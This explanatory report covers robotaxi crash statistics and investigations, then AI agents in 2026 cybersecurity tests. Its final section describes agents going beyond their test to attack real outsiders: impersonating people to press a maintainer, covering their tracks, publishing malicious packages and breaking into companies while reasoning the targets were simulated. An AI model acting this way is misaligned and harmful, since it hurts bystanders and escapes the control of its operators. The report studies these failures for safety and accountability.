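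The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, checked Waymo's record with a different method. Driverless car companies have had to report scrapes that no ordinary driver would, while about a third of human injury crashes go unreported. To correct for this, Waymo adds an estimate of the unreported injury crashes to the human total. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead read the reports on driverless cars and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles through the end of 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

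The close agreement on injuries is reassuring because the two methods start from very different injury crash rates for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 crashes per million miles and IIHS uses 1.27. Part of the difference arises because Waymo corrects for unreported crashes. Waymo also gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars do most of their driving, while IIHS averages over the whole urban area.

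IIHS's results varied by city. Waymo's rate for all crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Teoh and colleagues caution that the results may not hold in new cities or for other companies. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo publishes its mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for the other companies.

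Empty cars lower the injury figures because they have no occupants to injure. In IIHS's sample, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymos that crashed were empty. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes did. Empty cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of the reduction in injury crashes.

Crash rates also miss dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus, which Waymo's cars have done.

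### Which human drivers to compare with

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, published in January 2026, the transport writer Zipper challenged the claim that robotaxis had proved safer. A blog post, *We Absolutely Do Know That Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026), replied that the evidence pointed to an 80% to 90% lower risk of serious crashes.

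The average driver is the right comparison for predicting what happens if robotaxis replace typical drivers, but too lenient for judging whether a car drives as well as a careful person could. Waymo compares its cars with an attentive, sober driver in simulation, but can't do so with real crash rates because nobody knows how many miles such people drive. In a 25-million-mile study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than recent models, so newer safety equipment explains little of the gap.

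Professional drivers are a natural comparison for a taxi service. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans reported that Waymo's rate of crashes with deaths or serious injuries was 1.5 times that of New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts (Nessen, 2026, *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*). The researchers later retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data.

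The comparison had been fragile anyway. It set three Waymo crashes in 220 million miles against 16 in 1.75 billion for New York's drivers, and the margins of error overlapped. In one of the three, a Tesla travelling at 98 mph ploughed into cars waiting at a red light, one of which bumped a stopped, empty Waymo, as Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, describes. Without that single crash, the two rates would be equal. (A fair comparison would also have to remove the crashes that New York's drivers couldn't have avoided.)

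The injury definitions didn't match either. City Journal notes that the New York figures imply about one serious or fatal crash for every fatal crash among professional drivers, compared with 13 citywide. The most likely explanation is that the figures for professionals left out most serious injuries. For injuries of any severity, the same report gave Waymo 0.71 crashes per million miles and New York's professional drivers 2.15. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's record encouraging, but still recommends more miles of driving and a comparison with professional drivers before the city licenses robotaxis.

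### Too few miles to judge deaths

Kelly McGuinness, who co-wrote the report, told Nessen that claims about Waymo's safety are weakly supported because its cars haven't driven enough. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher quoted by Waymo, believes they have now driven enough to compare crash rates directly. They have driven enough to compare injury crashes, of which Waymo had about 183 against an expected 1,024, but not enough to compare deaths.

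Two of the three crashes in the New York comparison were fatal. One was the collision at the red light. In the other, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck the rider. With two events, the upper bound is 6.3 divided by 220 million miles, or about 2.9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers have about 2.2 on comparable streets, according to IIHS's data. (This is higher than RAND's 1.09 partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.) Waymo's record is therefore not yet enough to rule out a fatal-crash rate as high as the human one. If the rates were equal, there would still be about a 14% chance of Waymo having two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance.

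Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to judge deaths separately, and points to other evidence. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The sharp fall in serious injuries also makes a lower death rate likely, if Bishop is right to assume that the remaining crashes are no deadlier than those of human drivers.

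## Road tests that killed or injured people

Investigators have reconstructed a few crashes in enough detail to explain how an error got past the people and devices that should have stopped it, which crash rates don't show. In the best documented one, a test car killed a woman who had no part in the test.

### Six seconds in Tempe

A self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, on the night of Sunday 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division had fitted with its own automated driving system. A safety driver sat at the wheel. Uber was not carrying passengers in its test cars at the time, and this one was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route.

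The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The system tracked her until the crash but never correctly predicted her path.

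Uber's software classified every object it detected as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", which covered anything it could not identify. It then predicted the object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle's usual goal, for example, was to continue in its lane. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using that object's earlier positions.

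| Seconds before impact | Class given to Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
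| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking across the road, so her earlier positions would have shown that she was heading for the car's lane, but the software discarded them each time it changed its classification of her. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

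With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned a path around her on the right. With 1.2 seconds left, she had moved too far for that to work, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² per second.

In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this pause, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Uber relied on the safety driver to step in, but the car gave no alert when the pause began.

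The pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact. By then the software could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so the software sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gradually. The safety driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed from 44 mph mainly because it was approaching a right turn on its route.

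### Whether the car could have stopped

A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from a speed *v* travels *v*²/2*a* before it stops. At 44 mph (19.7 metres per second), braking at 7 m/s² takes

19.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 28 metres

Ignoring any delay in the brakes, the car could have stopped short of Herzberg if it had started to brake when it was more than 28 metres away, a distance it covered in 1.4 seconds. It had already been detecting her for 4.2 seconds when it reached that point.

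Uber limited how quickly braking could increase, so the car had to start braking earlier to stop in time. The limit was 5 m/s² per second, which meant the car took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and needed about 41 metres to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 2.1 seconds. The software was still predicting 2.5 seconds before impact that Herzberg would move along the next lane. If it had predicted her path correctly then, the car could have stopped just in time.

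The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software detected the emergency. Removing the one-second pause would not have prevented the collision, but it could have reduced the impact speed by an amount that can be estimated from the recorded speeds.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate impact speed |
|---|---|
| None until the pause ended, as happened | 39 mph |
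| Increasing by 5 m/s² per second, Uber's limit at the time | 31 mph |
| Increasing by 20 m/s² per second, the limit Uber adopted later | 22 mph |

The safety driver had more time to react than the software did. NTSB investigators found that she would have had a clear view of Herzberg for the full 5.6 seconds before impact. Four days after the crash, police put an officer with a bicycle at the site at the same time of night, and a second officer, driving the car, could see the first from 637 feet away. The second officer was travelling at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test overstates how far away a driver would normally see a pedestrian there. But the NTSB concluded that an attentive safety driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her more slowly.

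### The safeguards Uber removed

Volvo sells the XC90 with its own emergency braking, which can detect pedestrians, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies said they did this because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way of choosing between conflicting commands.

After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even when the driver did nothing, the car missed Herzberg in 17 of the 20 versions because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

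Those results are probably optimistic, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The real car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo said the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian. Still, even a system that performed less well than the simulated one could have saved Herzberg's life. Uber later solved the radar problem by changing the frequency of its own radars.

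Uber had also cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one employee sat ready to take over while a second, in the passenger seat, watched the car's path on a laptop and noted unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made notes easier to record, and gave both jobs to the driver. The company told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more test cars. The change increased the public's exposure to test cars and probably also the share of failures that nobody caught, both of which raise expected harm.

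### The safety driver's attention

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone, according to records from the streaming service. A camera in the car showed that she spent almost 11 of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving (34%) looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look down was on the same road on the previous lap and lasted 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final look began about six seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and lasted five seconds.

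If a second person had also looked away 34% of the time, but at unrelated times, both would have been looking away only about 12% of the time (0.34 × 0.34). A colleague in the next seat might also have discouraged her from watching a show.

The NTSB describes long spells of looking away as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people stop closely monitoring a system that seems to work. This driver had completed the route 73 times with the system in control. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. By the rule in the previous section, even a clean record over that distance rules out only death rates above about 500 times the human average, though it would have felt like strong evidence to someone in the car.

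Uber banned drivers from using phones and could have enforced the ban with the camera pointed at each driver, but managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone reported a violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers using phones, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The driver in this crash had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash.

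Uber also knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. It trained its safety drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies that did so, and drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians during tests. Uber's software could not handle these pedestrians, yet the company later made it easier for its drivers to miss them.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed several contributing factors, including Uber's poor assessment of risks and weak oversight of drivers, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement. Putting the driver first is reasonable if we consider only the last six seconds. But replacing the driver would have done little to make the next test safer, because a new driver would have had the same software, disabled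 automatic braking and long, uneventful shifts.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped road testing the day after the crash and resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² from that speed takes about 9 metres, a third of the distance needed at 44 mph. Each car again carried two people, and the second now had to watch the road as well as take notes. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift.

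Engineers kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause before braking. The software now braked hard even when this could only reduce the severity of a collision, not prevent it. It also kept a record of an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it accounted for the possibility that pedestrians might cross anywhere.

Uber then ran the new software in a simulation of the crash. The software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it, which prevented the collision. This confirms that the engineers had fixed the faults they knew about, but it is little evidence about other faults, since they had designed the changes with this case in mind. Uber also reported that removing the pause had not caused more false alarms, but this result covered only speeds up to 25 mph,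 while the original worry concerned cars travelling at up to 45 mph.

### The woman under the Cruise car

A second much-studied crash involved the commercial robotaxi service run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. California had allowed Cruise to run cars without safety drivers and to charge for rides. On the night of 2 October 2023, one of its cars was driving through San Francisco with nobody aboard. Remote staff could assist it, but none of them was watching it continuously.

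*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from an investigation that Cruise commissioned from a law firm and a team of engineers. The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and into the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic forced her to stop. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, and its driver later fled.

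About two seconds later, she came off the Nissan and into the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. The car could have avoided her by braking immediately, but it sent the command to brake about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Its left front wheel ran over her, and it stopped with her underneath.

The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second before moving again. Cruise had programmed its cars to reach a "minimal risk condition" after a crash, in this case by pulling over. That makes sense after a minor scrape in traffic, and the software had wrongly recorded a side impact. The car's body had blocked the lidar's view of the woman when the car hit her. An error in the car's map was also part of why it moved.

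The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her body kept one of the wheels from gripping properly, and the software stopped the car in response to the wheelspin, still without detecting that someone was trapped. Without the wheelspin, the car could have dragged her up to 100 feet. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for their permission to move, because it had recently been tracking a pedestrian who disappeared beside a collision.

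### What Cruise left out

The law firm's report holds that the crash would not have happened if the Nissan had not hit the woman first. Koopman accepts that this is narrowly true, but thinks a robotaxi has to cope with other people's mistakes. He also criticises the car for more than doubling its speed while the woman was in its lane, which it did because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California requires drivers to slow down for pedestrians in a crosswalk. The software had also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that could collide, but it did not account for how a collision between them could affect the robotaxi's lane.

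Some Cruise employees told the investigators that it was unrealistic to expect a car to keep track of a pedestrian in such an accident. But according to the engineers' report, an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise did not volunteer to regulators that its car had dragged the woman. The remote staff, contractors in Arizona, seem to have known almost at once, but the crisis team in San Francisco had to find out for itself early the next morning.

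The omission changed the apparent cause of her injuries. A human driver had thrown the woman in front of a robotaxi, which braked hard but couldn't stop in time. The robotaxi then injured her further because its software had misread the situation. A regulator who knew only about the initial collision would have had little reason to look for a fault that every car in the fleet might share.

Regulators ordered Cruise to suspend operations. The law firm blamed the suspension on poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise shut down its public robotaxi service for an extended period, dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce.

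### Hitting and being hit

Most crashes that involve automated cars are very different from these two. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes that occur while an automated driving system is in use or soon afterwards. In *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, Espeland (2026) sorted 1,493 of these crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. The other vehicle hit the automated one in 285 of the 303 sideswipes between light vehicles travelling in the same direction, and in 191 of 201 reversing crashes.

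About three-quarters of the driverless cars sideswiped by another vehicle were stopped, parked or picking up passengers. In some cases, a passenger opened a door into passing traffic. These crashes should be counted among the effects of putting robotaxis in traffic, but they aren't evidence that the software steered badly.

Sideswipe figures also show how hard it is to judge what safety drivers achieve. The test car hit the other vehicle in 8 of 24 sideswipes when a safety driver had deliberately switched off the system before the crash, compared with 8 of 242 when no safety driver was aboard. Safety drivers may have taken over because the car was already heading for trouble, or a hurried takeover may have caused some of the collisions. The reported figures don't show which explanation is right, and they leave out every crash that a safety driver prevented.

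The shift from tests to driverless operation shows clearly in the reports. Cars without a safety driver accounted for 5% of the light-vehicle crashes in 2021 and 89% in the first half of 2025, which Espeland attributes to the growth in driverless mileage. (Driverless does not always mean a paid service, since companies also test without a safety driver.)

Who hit whom is only a rough guide to fault. On 23 January 2026, for example, a driverless Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026). Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, so one question is whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly, which can't be judged from how the car braked.

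A crash record can also mislead when it consists mostly of other drivers' mistakes. Uber logged 37 crashes and other incidents in 18 months of automated testing before the Tempe crash, and none of them suggested that a test car might hit a pedestrian in the middle of the road. Other vehicles hit the test car in 33 of the incidents, and passers-by vandalised it in two. In one of the remaining two, the test car struck a bent post in a bicycle lane, and in the other, a safety driver swerved into a parked car while avoiding an oncoming one.

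### Avride's test cars with passengers

Avride's robotaxis usually made the mistake that led to their crashes, which is less common among automated cars. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 of the crashes in Dallas and Austin. According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), videos showed Avride's cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for vehicles ahead and hitting objects that partly blocked the lane. The crashes damaged property and allegedly caused one minor injury.

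A safety driver was in the driver's seat every time. In August, Avride recalled the software in all 223 of its systems. The car could veer or merge towards a vehicle in the next lane with too little warning for the safety driver to prevent a collision, according to the company's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026).

This is a different weakness from the one in Tempe, where an attentive driver would have had more than five seconds. The Tempe driver needed about a second to start steering after she looked up. A car moving sideways at 1 metre per second towards a vehicle 1 metre away hits it after one second. Better training and stricter monitoring can't give a driver more time, so such software errors have to be rare before the road test starts.

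Avride released three updates between January and March 2026 that restricted when its cars could change lanes. It finished installing the last one on 27 April, nine days before NHTSA opened its investigation. The company did not decide until August that the old fault warranted a recall, after NHTSA had asked for more information and Avride had reviewed its crashes, near misses and takeovers together. By 8 August, it had also installed a collision warning for safety drivers in 60% of the fleet.

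The recall covers only sideways movements, although NHTSA had also raised the failures to slow down and the collisions with objects. Avride said in its filing that NHTSA cited 21 incidents, but NHTSA's summary lists 16 crashes.

Avride's operation also shows that a field test can be a public service at the same time. Avride calls the cars "retrofitted test vehicles" in its filing, yet some of them have carried members of the public in Dallas through Uber's ride-hailing app since December 2025. Passengers choose to get in, but nearby drivers face the same risk whether the company calls the trip a test or a ride.

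### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's problems with school buses began with a software update to its driverless service, which was already running. Many US states, including Texas, require drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and children are getting on or off. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that in September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

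Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars were designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The fault began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a stopped school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way and drive past the bus to clear the road.

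Each part of the software had a sensible purpose, but their combination caused the fault. A test of the new prediction method would have found the fault only if it included a school bus that stayed still while the car waited. Waymo installed the release across its fleet in mid-September, so thousands of cars had the fault within weeks.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and the company updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. In December it formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

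In Austin, a Waymo stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district counted 19 violations by late November and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would comply. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined, saying it believed its software fixes were sufficient.

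Waymo tested two cars with seven school buses in a parking lot for four hours, but the official who supplied the buses counted two or three more violations afterwards. By late January 2026, the total in Austin had reached 23, according to Education Week (2026).

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

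In this case the software had behaved cautiously, and the remote worker meant to help it made the mistake. Remote workers can make mistakes, as safety drivers can. They also have only the information the car sends them, while a driver in the seat could have looked out of the window.

Five human drivers passed the same bus, one of them right behind the Waymo. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison helps show whether robotaxis make the road more dangerous. But a company can correct a fault in its whole fleet with one update, which nobody can do for human drivers, so it is reasonable to hold robotaxis to a higher standard once the fault is known.

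### The query into Waymo's fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether a recall had solved the problem. According to Claims Journal, the agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA will examine both the fix and the causes of the later incidents.

The fact that most of the violations came after the fix is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, while the period after the fix could cover most of a year. If a fleet had 10 violations in the first two months and 20 in the next ten, two-thirds would come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen by 60%. These numbers are invented because NHTSA has kept the real total confidential. Some of the later incidents may also have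 had other causes, as on 12 January.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). But citations are an incomplete measure. Someone has to record the violation and the police have to act on it, and the first known case in 2025 led to no citation. Schools also close for the summer, when Waymo's cars meet far fewer stopped school buses. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after the update, and how many they passed.

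## AI agents that acted against outsiders during tests

AI agents might behave differently when they are being tested, because they can search their instructions and surroundings for signs of a test. In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, agents attacked people and companies outside the test, sometimes while reasoning that their targets weren't real.

### How a model's view of the test changes the result

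The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model transcripts from tests and from real use and ask it to tell them apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on this task and human judges scored 0.92, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. But a model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested when no one asks.

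Developers count how often a model mentions a test without being prompted. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic found such remarks in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. This count misses cases where the model suspects a test but doesn't mention it.

Interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into readable text, may detect some of what the count misses. In September 2026, Anthropic used one on a long run of its model Mythos 5. In 234 of the run's actions, the model's written reasoning referred to its surroundings as simulated. In 44 of those actions (19%), the tool found a signal in the model's internal activity that the surroundings were real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the text such tools produce can be fabricated.

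None of these measurements shows whether awareness changes behaviour. To find out, researchers can edit the model's reasoning or the clues it is given, then run the model again. OpenAI and Apollo Research did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). Their models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were in a test than when they did not, so a test can make a model look safer than it will be in use.

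A simulated test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model that treats its surroundings as simulated may do things it would refuse to do to a real person. Bystanders are in most danger when a model treats a real setting as a simulation, because it may then do those things to real people.

### A British test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are practice networks built to resemble real ones. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools. It also switched off the filters that block cyberattacks in public versions of the models, to measure the most the models could do.

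According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

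Most of the 19 actions were part of one Mythos 5 agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers and posed as several invented people to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One agent left public offers to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts and material.

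UK AISI found no resulting harm, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) repeated that finding in October. A maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. These bystanders did the job a safety driver does in a road test, but without knowing there was a test. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided.

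AISI learned what was happening on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the experiment was reasonable practice but that such monitoring should have been running from the start. (AISI has since tightened its controls.)

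The table gives a poor estimate of how often each model would do this. By the rule for rare harm, even 44 runs without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 7%, and these 44 runs were split among five models. The rule also assumes that runs are independent, but these were not, because some agents built on what others had left.

Flaws in the test contributed to the agents' behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to go outside the challenge to solve it. The instructions also did not forbid deceiving people. But agents also targeted outsiders in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge, so the mistake doesn't fully explain their behaviour. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how likely they would be to act this way outside a test.

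### Four break-ins that Anthropic found in its own records

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents within a day or so, although it had meant to keep its tests off the internet. Anthropic reached two of the three victims before it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

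The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, while gathering transcripts for METR. The first search had relied on an AI agent and missed a whole set of runs with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security, and found nothing else as serious.

All four incidents happened in practice environments built by the security company Irregular. The agent had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data, an exercise called "capture the flag". Anthropic told the agent in its prompts that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. Anthropic also set no limits in the prompts on where the agent could look.

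| Model | What it did | Harm that Anthropic found | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Copied hundreds of user records and deleted a user's account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software on PyPI, a public library of Python programs | Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the agent entered a security company's live database | The session timed out while the agent prepared another release |
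| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Downloaded files and planted a program for controlling the system remotely | The agent recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside organisation's machine | Changed its settings and read one person's personal information | The agent used up its budget |

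The software on PyPI looks like the most serious case, though it may have done less damage than the number of affected systems implies. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that deliberately install new software to check it for threats. PyPI removed the package within an hour. One of the companies still lost control of a database, even though the agent had not chosen any of them as a target.

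In two of the incidents, the exercise had stopped working before the agent acted against outsiders. The internal model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The Opus 4.6 agent accidentally cut off its own target, recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to quit, but a fault in the test kept the quit command from working. The agent tried to quit seven more times during the run, and between those attempts it broke into a stranger's computer.

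### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic judged that the first three incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment* (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend). The models had been misinformed about the internet, so they could "arguably reasonably" mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic was also encouraged that its newest model had stopped when it recognised a real company.

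By September, Anthropic had found two alignment problems. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when that could do harm. The company said it should not have relied on what its models had written to make such strong claims about what they believed.

Most of the evidence for the change came from Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems around it gave the year as 2026. To check whether this was an honest mistake, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the evidence from the run, one piece at a time and without the history. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems, while the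 model had clearly labelled only 1% that way during the run.

Anthropic then replayed the moment when the model committed to its plan, changing the evidence just before it. When the signs of a real network were stronger, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

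A model with an honest but mistaken belief should change its behaviour when the belief weakens. Mythos 5 mostly did not do this, which is hard to reconcile with the July diagnosis. It also acknowledged possible real-world harm more often when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13% normally).

Momentum seems to explain part of the behaviour. The model stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the exercise just before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

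Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed it had agreed to take part. In replays, it engaged with the company's system 69% of the time, and a registration record showing a long-established business made no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model did nothing beyond reading. A firm instruction from the operator cut engagement to zero. When Anthropic asked the model who had authorised the attack, it admitted every time that nobody had.

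The internal model's decision to stop, which had reassured Anthropic in July, turned out to be partly luck. The company replayed the run from the moment of recognition for up to ten actions, and the model stopped in 5.5% of replays. If every further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the attack could have gone on much longer.

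When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the same model quit a broken task without penalty, the model quit in every replay that started when its target disappeared.

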